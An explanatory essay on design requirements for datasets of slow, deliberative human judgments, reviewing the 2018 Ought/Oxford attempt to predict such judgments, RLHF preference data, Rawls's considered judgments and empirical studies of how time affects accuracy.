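# Design requirements for datasets of deliberative human judgments

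## What counts as a deliberative judgment, and why a dataset of them is wanted

A deliberative judgment is one that a person reaches after extended thinking, research or discussion. A doctor who advises a patient after a thorough examination makes one, and so does a researcher who rates a new paper after reading it closely. AI developers train and test their systems on human judgments, but most of the judgments they collect take seconds, and they rarely record how long a person took or what the person knew. A dataset of deliberative judgments would contain slower ones, with enough information about each for an outsider to tell how much to trust it.

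Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, tried to build such a dataset in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They call a judgment fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people, and they use "slow" and "deliberative" interchangeably. The split resembles the psychologists' distinction between quick intuition and effortful reasoning, but it depends on how long the judgment takes and whether the person uses outside information, not on the mental process. Someone who reasons analytically for twenty seconds has still made a fast judgment. These criteria are practical because a researcher can time a person and log the pages she opens but cannot observe her reasoning directly.

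How long a judgment must take to count as slow depends on the task. Evans and colleagues at one point count an answer after ten minutes as fast, because the full task would take hours, but elsewhere they give five or ten minutes as an example of slow judgment. A dataset that records how many minutes each judgment took is therefore more useful than one that only labels it fast or slow.

### Hard cases

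A deliberative judgment is different from an expert's label or a correct answer. A radiologist who looks at a scan for two seconds and correctly spots a tumour has made a fast judgment, despite her expertise. Her years of training do not count, because only the time after she meets the question does. A student who spends a day checking the sources of a lecture has made a deliberative judgment even if he reaches the wrong verdict. There need not be a correct answer. Someone reviewing a non-fiction book may ask whether he personally learned anything from it, as well as whether it gets the facts right.

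A juror who daydreams through two hours in the jury room is a harder case. His vote meets the definition, since two hours passed and the trial gave him plenty of outside information, but nobody would want it as an example of careful thought. It seems best to keep the definition and treat elapsed time as evidence of thinking, not proof of it. A designer can then ask for the traces that thinking usually leaves, such as notes, searches, changes of mind and written reasons. Deliberative judgments also differ from group deliberation, which in a jury produces a shared verdict. A deliberative judgment belongs to one person, who may have learned a lot from the discussion and still been outvoted.

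Datasets of academic referees' scores exist, but as Evans and colleagues note, the referees do not disclose whether they spent ten minutes or two hours. Many of these scores are probably deliberative judgments, though users of the data cannot tell which. A "slow" label is also unreliable evidence of deliberation, because people in the 2018 project could finish early, and some "slow" answers may have taken 30 seconds or less.

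A published ruling by a professional fact-checker is clearly a deliberative judgment, but it is easy to mistake for ground truth. Evans and colleagues treated rulings from the website PolitiFact as the correct answers when they scored everyone else. In a footnote, they concede that this ground truth is "just an especially slow judgment" by an expert. If a volunteer researches a claim for an hour and disagrees with PolitiFact, two deliberative judgments conflict, and whoever runs the study chooses which one to treat as correct.

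### Rawls's considered judgments

The political philosopher John Rawls had an older idea that sounds almost the same. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for principles that could settle conflicts between people's interests. He planned to gather the moral judgments of sensible people and find principles that would reproduce them, so he had to say which people and which of their judgments count.

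A competent judge, for Rawls, has at least normal intelligence. She knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, plus the particular facts of the case. She is reasonable, which means that she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, will reconsider her opinion and tries to allow for her own biases. And she has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, either from her own life or through imagination. Rawls refuses to define competence by the verdicts a person gives. If he picked judges because they already followed his principles, their agreement with those principles would prove nothing. (Anyone who picks experts because they give the expected answers has the same problem.)

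He then puts seven conditions on the judgment itself, and most of them would be a bad fit for a dataset.

| Rawls's condition on the judgment | Should a dataset require it? |
|---|---|
| The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict | Preferably, and the designer should record any pressure on the judge |
| The judge does not stand to gain personally from the verdict | Preferably; payment should not favour one answer |
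| The case is a real conflict of interests, likely to arise in ordinary life and preferably not especially difficult | No, since extra time should matter most on difficult questions |
| A careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has a chance to state their side | Yes for the inquiry; a hearing only makes sense in a dispute |
| The judge feels certain | No, since doubtful answers are informative too |
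| Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases, at different times | No; researchers should measure agreement instead of requiring it |
| The judge does not consciously apply ethical principles | No; judges may use any principle they like |

Rawls's last condition allows the judgment to follow a long inquiry, as long as the judge does not derive it from the principles it will be used to test.

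Some philosophers also object to the demand for certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that Rawls kept a version of it in 1971, when he reduced his other conditions to the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. Critics reply that low confidence is no reason to discard a judgment before reflection begins. For example, someone with far-right commitments might feel a faint, unsure pull towards equality, which he could not consider if he had to start only from judgments he is confident about. The objection looks even stronger for a dataset, because one containing only certain answers could not show whether people know when they are likely to be wrong.

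Rawls also says that a considered judgment includes no reasons, only a preference in view of the facts. A dataset should include written rationales as well, because they are one of the few ways to distinguish careful jurors from inattentive ones.

### How human judgments enter AI training

An annotator is a person who supplies judgments for a dataset, whether as a paid worker, a volunteer or an expert. In a typical task, the annotator reads a question and two answers from an AI model and picks the better one. Records of such choices are called preference data.

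Their best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Then the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers.

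The reward model usually rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer gets a score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that annotators choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula leaves out how long an annotator took and what she knew, so a three-second click counts as much as a three-hour review. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), the standard model also assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. Some variants help by adding a number for how closely each annotator's choices follow the scores, but they still leave out why one annotator is more reliable than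 another.

Relying on quick judgments was no great drawback at first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Most people can see at a glance which of two clips looks more like a backflip, but not which of two legal arguments is sound.

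Lambert warns that preference data for text easily picks up biases towards long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and flattery, all of which a reader notices before checking whether the content is true. Some interfaces let annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce the rating to "A or B" before training the reward model. Lambert also describes how AI feedback now replaces or extends much of the human data, and how developers use automatic checks in fields like mathematics. Much of the remaining human effort goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do, where a quick human opinion is presumably least useful.

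### Irving and Askell's argument

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the general case against relying on direct answers in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They expect a direct answer to reflect mostly fast, rule-of-thumb thinking, along with biases such as favouring one's own group. People may also lack the knowledge a question requires. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions need more specialties than any one person has. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too big to work through.

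Their fourth reason is that the correct answer can differ between communities. In a trust game, one player hands over money and a second player decides how much to give back. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half. A researcher could learn this by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but asking how much most players do return would give the wrong answer.

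Irving and Askell still believe that a right answer exists in such cases. It is the answer a person would give if somebody pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, and if she had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as she liked. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from Rawls, who used it for something more specific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person using Rawls's method adjusts her principles and her judgments to each other until they agree. In the narrow version she mostly looks for principles that fit what she already thinks. In the wide version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories, and may end up changing her mind completely. The wide version in its pure form is "impossibly demanding", and Rawls himself doubted that anyone could reach it.

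Irving and Askell are unsure whether the idea is well defined for real people. They cite Sugden, who says a human being is not "a neoclassically rational entity" inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If there is no perfectly rational person underneath, removing the errors might not leave one definite answer. Irving and Askell also expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing after this reflection. They think an AI system facing such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either view or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

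No dataset can contain answers from people with unlimited time and knowledge, but one can contain what real people think after an hour or a week, which removes some of the limits. Research fills gaps in knowledge and time helps with long problems, but bias may well survive both, and in the trust game the remedy is to ask a better question. Evans and colleagues compare human thought to a computation that can be stopped at any moment for a rough answer and improves the longer it runs. They admit that some problems are different, since a person halfway through a long calculation may have no idea of the result. Researchers can partly test these doubts by collecting each person's answers at several points in time and checking whether they settle down, and whether different people settle on the same answer.

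### What the dataset would be for

The most obvious use for deliberative judgments is as a training target. Suppose a student wants video lectures for a thesis on Chinese history. A recommender system trained on clicks will find lectures that look good, but the student would rather have the judgment of someone who tracked down the sources. Some researchers also hope to make AI safer by having it decide at each step as a human would, and Evans and colleagues think this is promising only if the AI imitates deliberative judgments.

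Researchers could also use the dataset to test ways for people to oversee AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In debate, the method Irving and Askell discuss, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. To test whether honest arguments win, an experimenter needs an independent source for the right answer. Where no answer key exists, the verdicts of experts, or of people who had more time to think, could stand in for one, though people who think for longer may share the judge's blind spots. How judges reach their verdicts also matters. When Irving and Askell tried an informal debate on theoretical computer science, with people as the debaters, a lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, and the honest debater did not realise what the judge was thinking.

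Finally, the dataset could show when quick judgments are good enough. Quick and careful viewers will agree that an inaudible lecture is useless, but they may disagree about a polished lecture full of errors. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a fast and a deliberative judgment from the same person on the same question. This use may require the least labor. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* estimates that a single label could take five hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, a million labels would take 2,500 people a year, while a check with 1,000 labels would take two or three people a year.

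For these purposes a dataset has to meet six requirements:

- The designer records the time each annotator actually used as well as the time allowed, and collects paired judgments where possible.
- The designer states which sources, people and AI tools the annotator may consult.
- The record shows how the annotator reached the answer, including searches, changes of mind and a rationale.
- The designer provides evidence that the annotator is qualified to judge this kind of question.
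- Annotators state their confidence as a number, on enough questions with known answers to show how often they are right at each level of confidence.
- Where nobody can check the answer, some annotators judge the same question again later, and the designer keeps their disagreements in the data.

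## The 2018 attempt to build such a dataset

Evans and colleagues wanted to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought, without needing the person to do that thinking every time. The plan dates from 2016 or earlier, since Kumar (2016) lists it in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* under the title "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals". A grant of about $227,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, funded this work and other research on how machines could infer human preferences.

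The 2018 project used fast judgments as its easy-to-collect signal. Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, give the example of Alice, who reads Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of government as governor of Massachusetts. After 20 seconds, she puts the chance that it is true at 50%. After about five minutes of research, she lowers it to 20%, and after about five days she would say 0%. These made-up numbers illustrate the data the researchers hoped to collect. An algorithm trained on many early answers and a few final ones might learn when the early ones are good enough.

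Other people's answers could help too. If Alice and Bob have agreed about most films, Bob's rating of a new film is evidence about what Alice will think of it. Recommender systems use this method, called collaborative filtering, and Evans and colleagues applied it to judgments that change over time.

An easier option was to train a system on fast judgments alone. Evans thought this might work well at first, because fast and slow judgments are correlated, but he expected them to diverge eventually. He wanted a system that used fast judgments as evidence but still had slow judgments as its target, and that took about as many resources to train and run as one trained only on fast judgments.

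### What the tasks and the data had to be like

Evans and colleagues set four criteria for a task, one of which was that a general version of it should be "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need roughly human-level intelligence to solve it. They did not expect any algorithm of the time to do so, but they hoped for one that would predict confidently where it had found a pattern and cautiously everywhere else.

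Fast judgments also had to be informative about slow ones, although some questions should be too hard for a quick guess. Thinking or gathering evidence had to improve people's answers. Finally, the task needed an answer key, which deliberative judgments do not always have, so that researchers could check whether extra time made people more accurate or only more confident.

They wanted four things from the data as well:

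- The dataset should be large and clean, with many questions and many judgments from each person. People who are bored or still learning the task add noise.
- Fast and slow judgments should be correlated, but not so closely that the slow ones add nothing.
- People should differ, in overall skill or in what they know about, so that it helps to know who is answering.
- Questions should differ in how people answer them, so that an algorithm can learn from the question itself.

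### Fermi comparisons and political statements

The first task, Fermi comparisons, is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for his rough estimates. Participants decide whether one quantity is smaller than another without looking anything up. An easy question is whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. A harder one is whether the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million.

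A few minutes can help with the harder question, since most people could do little more than guess in 15 seconds. There are 2,400 quarters in $600, and a quarter weighs a fifth of an ounce, so the coins weigh 480 ounces, or 30 pounds. Canada covers a little under 3.9 million square miles. The product is roughly 116 million, so the statement is true. Someone who only half remembers these figures can still answer correctly, because the threshold is almost three times the real value.

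In the second task, Politifact, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They saw background information about the statement and could use a search engine. One statement was that Congressman James Langevin "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants". A search should turn up the vote fairly quickly. It is harder to settle whether "no one" wanted the engine, and participants had to guess how strictly the fact-checkers read the phrase.

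In both tasks, people gave the probability that a statement was true. Their score was the squared difference between that probability and the truth, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. The average of these scores is the Brier score, and lower is better. An answer of 70% scores 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false. Answering 50% to everything guarantees a score of 0.25.

### From paid workers to volunteers

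For a pilot study, the researchers recruited 250 people per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. They screened out anyone who failed a standard reasoning test. Each worker answered the same question four times, with a total of 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for Fermi questions and 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for Politifact questions. Workers got a fixed payment plus a bonus that depended on their squared error. After each batch of ten questions, they could continue only if they had been right at least 70% of the time, so the better workers probably supplied a disproportionate share of the 37,562 responses.

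In the pilot, Evans reports, accuracy on Fermi rose with time, from 59% for the quickest answers to 79% for the slowest. On Politifact it rose less, from 56% to 65%, and the average squared error got worse with time. The workers' confidence grew faster than their accuracy, and squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Evans and colleagues gave up on paid workers for the main study because they found it hard to design a payment scheme that encouraged honest effort without cheating. A worker could answer 50% every time, which takes no work and never scores worse than 0.25, or look up the answers to the Fermi questions. A bigger bonus for accuracy gives workers more reason to try, but also more reason to cheat.

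They turned to volunteers, recruited through social media, who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Evans worked, advertised the tasks as games that anyone could play without signing up. The volunteers used a web app called ThinkAgain. Instead of money, Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and calibration (whether the things they called 90% likely were true about 90% of the time). Volunteers who want this feedback have no reason to cheat, but they can still leave after a few questions.

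Each volunteer gave three answers per question. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for the fast answer, then 60 more seconds to change it, then another 180. On Politifact questions, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A "slow" judgment therefore took at most 4 minutes and 15 seconds on Fermi and 8 minutes on Politifact. The examples that motivated the project included jury verdicts and hiring decisions. Ought estimated that a slow label could take up to five hours, nearly forty times the Politifact limit.

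The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 statements. The median participant answered only five questions in each task, about half as many as the median paid worker in the pilot. Only one of the three answers to each question was slow, so there were about 2.6 slow judgments per Fermi question and 1.5 per political statement, and for many statements an algorithm could learn from the slow judgments of only one or two people.

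### How well algorithms predicted the slow answers

The researchers then defined a prediction problem. Write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives on question q at stage t, where t is 0 for fast, 1 for medium and 2 for slow. An algorithm produces a prediction ĥ(q, u, 2) of each slow judgment in a test set T, and its loss is the mean squared error:

L = (1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]², summed over all pairs (q, u) in T.

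The algorithm's target is Alice's opinion. If her slow answer is 80% and the algorithm predicts 60%, the error is 0.04, whether or not the statement is true. In the pilot, the algorithms had tried to predict the answer key. Evans explains in his talk that the researchers changed the target because they ultimately cared about judgments that depend on a person's preferences, which have no answer key.

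The training data contained fast, medium and slow judgments, and the same people and questions could appear in both the training and test sets. Evans and colleagues therefore removed a person's medium judgment from the training data whenever their slow judgment on the same question was in the test set. In 80% of these cases, they also removed the person's fast judgment. So for most test questions, the algorithm had to predict a person's slow judgment from their judgments on other questions and other people's judgments on the same question.

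They also hid many of the remaining slow judgments, to imitate a designer who could collect only a few. "Light" masking kept 10% of them and "heavy" masking kept 3%. The table gives the errors for most of the methods they tried.

| Method | Fermi: all slow judgments | Fermi: 10% kept | Fermi: 3% kept | Politifact: all slow judgments | Politifact: 10% kept | Politifact: 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
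| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Hierarchical linear regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (matrix factorisation) | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (nearest neighbours) | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
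| Told the truth; predicts full confidence in it | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Told the truth; predicts the usual human answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Taking square roots converts the errors to percentage points. Always predicting 50% typically misses a person's slow answer by about 37 points. The best algorithm reduced this to 31 points on Fermi and 35 on Politifact, so it had learned very little on political statements.

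The winning method is also a bad sign for a dataset meant to reward algorithms for modeling people and questions. Hierarchical linear regression pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a trend over time, without using who gave each answer or what the question says. The neural method, which was designed to learn about both, hardly beat a constant prediction of 50% on Fermi.

Masking slow judgments reduced the regression's performance less than one might expect. With only 3% of them, it kept about 60% of its advantage over the constant guess on Fermi and about 70% on Politifact. This is limited evidence that fast judgments can replace slow ones elsewhere, because the slow judgments in this dataset often closely resembled the fast ones, which made them easier to do without.

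The last two rows come from models that were told the true answer. One of them predicted that everybody would give the truth with full confidence, and it did much worse than predicting 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes. Its error is the average squared distance between people's answers and the truth, which is also the average Brier score of those answers. The volunteers' slow judgments must therefore have averaged about 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact. The volunteers had up to eight minutes and a search engine, but they barely improved on the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

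Like the workers in the pilot, the volunteers seem to have been far too sure of themselves rather than too cautious. A perfectly calibrated person has an expected Brier score of 0.25 minus the mean squared distance of her answers from 50%. On Politifact that distance was 0.137 (the error of the constant guess), so answers as confident as the volunteers' would have scored about 0.11 if that confidence had been justified.

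The other informed model was given whether each statement was true, and predicted the usual human answer to true or false statements accordingly. On Politifact it beat every real algorithm. Evans and colleagues conclude that a model with the language and reasoning skills to work out the truth would also predict people better. On Fermi, the regression beat this informed model when it had at least 10% of the slow judgments. Knowing the right answer isn't enough to predict which questions people tend to get wrong, and people did so badly on some Fermi questions that the average score was worse than 0.25.

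### What Evans and colleagues thought went wrong

Evans and colleagues' first complaint was that fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Many people began at 50% and then moved up or down, while those who began confident seldom moved. For the next attempt, the researchers recommend a task that requires more thinking and research, and in which a little more work gives a slightly better answer. People are reluctant to keep going if the next ten minutes will probably be wasted. Such a task would also allow more measurements between the first guess and the final answer.

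Fermi questions only partly fit this description. Working out the weight of the quarters helps, but someone who has no idea how big Canada is may stay stuck however long she thinks. Checking the references in a lecture seems to fit better, since the student learns a bit more about whether to trust the rest from each source he tracks down.

They also could not tell real differences in skill from noise. They split the Fermi data at random into two halves, ranked people by their scores on one half and checked how the same people did on the other, but they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a set of slides about the project, lists the failure to identify really good annotators as a separate limitation. The slides are unsigned but probably by the researcher Gavin Leech, since Leech's *Research* includes a journal-club talk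 with that title. Five answers are clearly too few to separate skill from luck, and the section on expertise considers how many are needed.

Evans and colleagues suggest collecting many more answers from each person and reducing noise with practice questions, clearer wording and tasks that keep people's attention. They point out that the answers contained little information. People chose one of 20 probabilities for a statement that was either true or false, and many gave 95–100% on easy questions and 50–55% on hard ones. Richer answers, such as a number on a scale, a choice among many categories or a written review, would help but would be harder for algorithms to predict.

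Part of this explanation is hard to reconcile with the results. Evans and colleagues say that people generally assigned true statements probabilities between 60% and 100%, which left little room for variation. If nearly all the answers had been that good, and answers to false statements had mirrored them, the average Brier score could not have been much above 0.16. The actual scores of 0.216 and 0.242 imply that a fair number of people gave answers well on the wrong side of 50%. The answers therefore varied considerably, but there were too few per person to show whether the variation came from differences between people or from chance.

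Another of their remedies is to stop asking people to guess the truth. They had tried this in a third task, which asked researchers to judge how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, rather than whether a conference should accept them. People should differ on this for good reasons. Ought notes, for example, that one reader wants detailed proofs and another prefers an explanation in words. Volunteers would get recommendations of papers they might like, but too few took part. The team abandoned the task, although they still thought some version of it was worth doing.

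The third problem was that algorithms could not make use of the questions themselves. An algorithm that relies only on other people's answers cannot make useful predictions about a question that nobody has answered yet. The questions clearly varied in difficulty, but each task had fewer than 2,500 of them, and predicting what people will find hard takes a lot of knowledge about the world. When Evans and colleagues tried language models on such a small dataset, the models tended to memorise the training examples. Evans and colleagues propose collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments to keep the cost down, or choosing a task closer to what language models could already do, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

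This last diagnosis is probably the most outdated. Today's language models encode far more knowledge about the world than those of 2018, and they might not need millions of examples to predict which Fermi questions people find hard. But the old political statements are now a worse test, because current models may have been trained on PolitiFact's rulings.

### Bad tasks or a bad idea

Most of these failures came from the two tasks and the way the team collected the data. Nobody in the project spent five hours on a question, so the results provide little evidence about whether a quick answer can predict a five-hour one. In most test cases, the algorithms also lacked the person's own fast answer, which was the most obvious evidence to use. Where the researchers did compare fast and slow answers directly, the results were encouraging. People tended to keep their confident first answers and change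 their uncertain ones, so a first answer gives some indication of where more time would be worthwhile.

Other difficulties would remain even with a better task. Fast judgments have to predict slow ones, but not too well, and a designer can't tell whether a task meets this requirement without first collecting some slow judgments. Looking for individual differences may also conflict with having an answer key. If everyone is trying to find the truth and has enough time and evidence, they should give much the same answer, so better deliberation leaves fewer individual differences to predict. Questions of taste or usefulness avoid this problem, but they have no answer key to show whether the extra hour improved people's judgments.

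Recruiting and motivating participants was also difficult. Paid workers had incentives to put in little effort or cheat, and volunteers left after a handful of questions that took a few minutes each. The one task that needed specialists did not attract enough of them. Harder tasks with longer time limits are the right remedy for judgments that are too similar, but they make recruitment more difficult. The *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* slides jokingly describe the project as a clever way to spend a million dollars without getting a conference paper. The actual grant was under $250,000, and a second attempt with judgments that really take hours could easily cost more.

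Ought has discontinued ThinkAgain, but the data and code remain public, along with a script that generates new Fermi questions. Anyone who tries again could begin with a much smaller study by giving twenty or thirty people an hour on each of a few questions, recording their answers along the way, and measuring how much the answers change after the first minute. This would take a few hundred hours of work. If the answers hardly change, the designer needs a different task.

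## Time: how long judges are given and how long they take

The time allowed is the limit the designer sets for each question, and the time used is how long the annotator spends on it. An annotator given an hour may use six minutes or all of it. The designer can vary the time allowed in an experiment to test whether more time helps. The time used is a poor guide to this because it depends on the question and the person.

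### Why slow answers can look worse

People tend to spend longer on hard questions and they get more of them wrong, so slow answers can look less accurate than quick ones even when extra time helps. Suppose annotators answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions at their own pace, and the designer sorts the answers into quick and slow. The numbers below are invented.

| Questions | Quick answers | Slow answers |
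|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 44 of 80 right (55%) |
| All | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 63 of 100 right (63%) |

Slow answers were correct more often than quick ones on both easy and hard questions. They look worse overall only because most of them were answers to hard questions, so a designer who saw only the bottom row might tell annotators to hurry. At the quick success rates, annotators would get 130 of the 200 questions right, compared with 150 at the slow rates.

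Sorting questions by difficulty helps, but the designer rarely knows how hard a question is for a particular person. It is more reliable to assign time limits at random, giving each annotator either one minute or ten on each question with equal probability. Hard questions and careful annotators then fall under each limit about equally often. The designer should compare everyone given ten minutes with everyone given one, including those who finished early. Dropping the early finishers from the ten-minute group would mostly remove people who found their question easy, so the two groups would again differ in how hard their questions were.

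This comparison measures the effect of allowing more time. If people seldom use the longer limit, the effect will be small even when thinking helps a lot. A designer who has logged the time used can correct for this:

effect per extra minute = (accuracy with long limit − accuracy with short limit) / (average minutes used with long limit − average minutes used with short limit).

If accuracy rises from 60% to 66% and people use three more minutes on average, each extra minute adds about two percentage points. The formula assumes that the time limit affects answers only through the minutes people use. That assumption would be false if a countdown clock made people panic.

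### What logged times can and cannot tell a designer

In *LOUC* (Solomon, Genossar and colleagues, 2023), 147 annotators, a mix of online workers and students, decided whether fields in two databases of purchase orders meant the same thing. They all judged the same 30 pairs of fields, taking about 15 seconds per pair, and stated their confidence. The faster annotators were better calibrated, while the slower ones were more under-confident, meaning that they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Calibration was also worse on the questions that took people longest.

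The slower annotators' under-confidence is no reason to set shorter time limits. Everyone answered the same questions, so the slower annotators did not get a harder set. But they may have found the questions harder, or they may be hesitant people who both take longer and state lower confidence. Under-confidence also isn't always a sign of poor work. Solomon and colleagues point out that if two annotators state the same confidence, the more accurate one is the more under-confident, so the slower annotators may even have been more accurate.

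The slow group also seems to have been tiny. Its members averaged 35 seconds slower than the mean, while the fast group averaged only 0.8 seconds faster. If both figures are relative to the mean of all 147 annotators, the slow group must have had about three people for the differences to cancel out.

To compare single decisions, Solomon and colleagues subtract the average time for the question, which they treat as a sign of its difficulty, and then adjust for how fast the annotator usually is. This removes the difficulty that everyone shares, but not the difficulty of a question that confuses one annotator in particular, who will still be slow and probably less sure of the answer. To separate the effect of time from the effect of being stuck, the designer has to assign time limits regardless of annotators' progress.

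The relation between time and accuracy can change direction from one question to the next. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) studied paid workers who decided whether a web page was about a name in a news article. Overall, very quick and very slow answers were the least accurate. Of 13 correct matches with enough answers to analyse separately, three had better answers at longer times, two had worse ones, and the rest showed no clear pattern. A worker may need to open the page to tell which "Southern Avenue" an article means. Workers can match "Switzerland" at a glance, and the best answers from Indian workers took 5 to 20 seconds.

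Some of the slowest times may include breaks, because the records measured time from when a worker accepted a task to when she submitted it. Venanzi and colleagues used these times in an algorithm that estimates a plausible range for each question and gives less weight to workers whose times often fall outside it. Its labels were up to 11% more accurate than those of competing methods. Completion times can therefore help a designer spot inattention, but they don't show what effect more time would have had.

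### Two answers to the same headline

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tried to change how much people thought and measured the effect on their judgments of news headlines. About a thousand online workers each saw 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Half were true and half were false, and half favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. Participants said whether each headline accurately described something that had happened.

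Most participants gave two answers for each headline. They had seven seconds for the first, the average time people in an earlier test needed to read a headline. They also had to remember the positions of five dots in a four-by-four grid, which left them little mental capacity for reasoning. They then saw the headline again, with no dots and no time limit, and gave a final answer. A separate group gave only one answer for each headline, at their own pace.

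In their final answers, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. One measure of this effect is the odds that a person accepts a true headline divided by the odds that she accepts a false one. This ratio was about 1.4 times as large in the final answers as in the first ones (a coefficient of 0.36 on the logarithmic scale, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.52). For example, people who at first accepted 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones would end up accepting 60% of the true ones and about 23% of the false ones. In a preliminary test, in which another 623 people judged politically neutral headlines, the ratio grew by a factor of about 1.6.

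The group that answered once also did better than the other group did in its hurried first answers, by almost the same amount (0.34), so seeing the headline twice probably doesn't alone explain why final answers improved. People gave the hurried answers under both a short time limit and a memory task, so a designer who changes only the limit may see a smaller effect.

The comparison between groups also showed that, on neutral headlines, people who answered once told true from false better than people giving a final answer after a hurried one. The ratio for those who answered once was about 1.3 times as large. Bago and colleagues call this anchoring, because the first answer seems to limit the second. With political headlines, they found this effect only when the headline went against the reader's own side.

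When judgments are collected in pairs, giving a fast answer first may make the deliberative answer worse, so a dataset that collects both from everyone will probably understate how much extra time can improve judgments. The remedy is to include a group of people who give only the final answer, as the experiment did.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

People can judge a headline quickly, but US patent examiners spend an average of nineteen hours on an application, including time spent searching for earlier inventions and arguing with the applicant's lawyer. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested what happens when the Patent Office cuts those hours.

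The Office gives each examiner an expected number of hours per application. The number depends on the field and falls by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion in pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, it drops from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 hours at grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman used records of about 1.4 million applications and 9,000 examiners to compare each examiner before and after promotion.

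A patent examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points as the hours she was given fell by about half. The lower figure accounts for years of experience. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take especially long to write.

Promotions are not random, and other things change with them. At the top two steps, examiners also gain more authority to sign off on their own work. But grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, where supervision stayed the same. After accounting for experience, about two-thirds of the rise came before any change in supervision. Senior examiners also don't receive better applications, since supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field.

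Showing that the extra patents were mistakes is harder. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. To support this, they checked how the same inventions fared in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar rules and spend more on each application. Inventions that received American patents after the cuts in hours were less likely to receive patents there. The researchers had no answer key, so they used the judgments of better-resourced offices as a partial substitute.

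According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), the two researchers estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 points. This estimate is less certain than the effect of the cuts, because doubling would give a grade 7 examiner in artificial intelligence 90 hours, far more than anyone in that field had in the data, and at some point more hours must stop making a difference.

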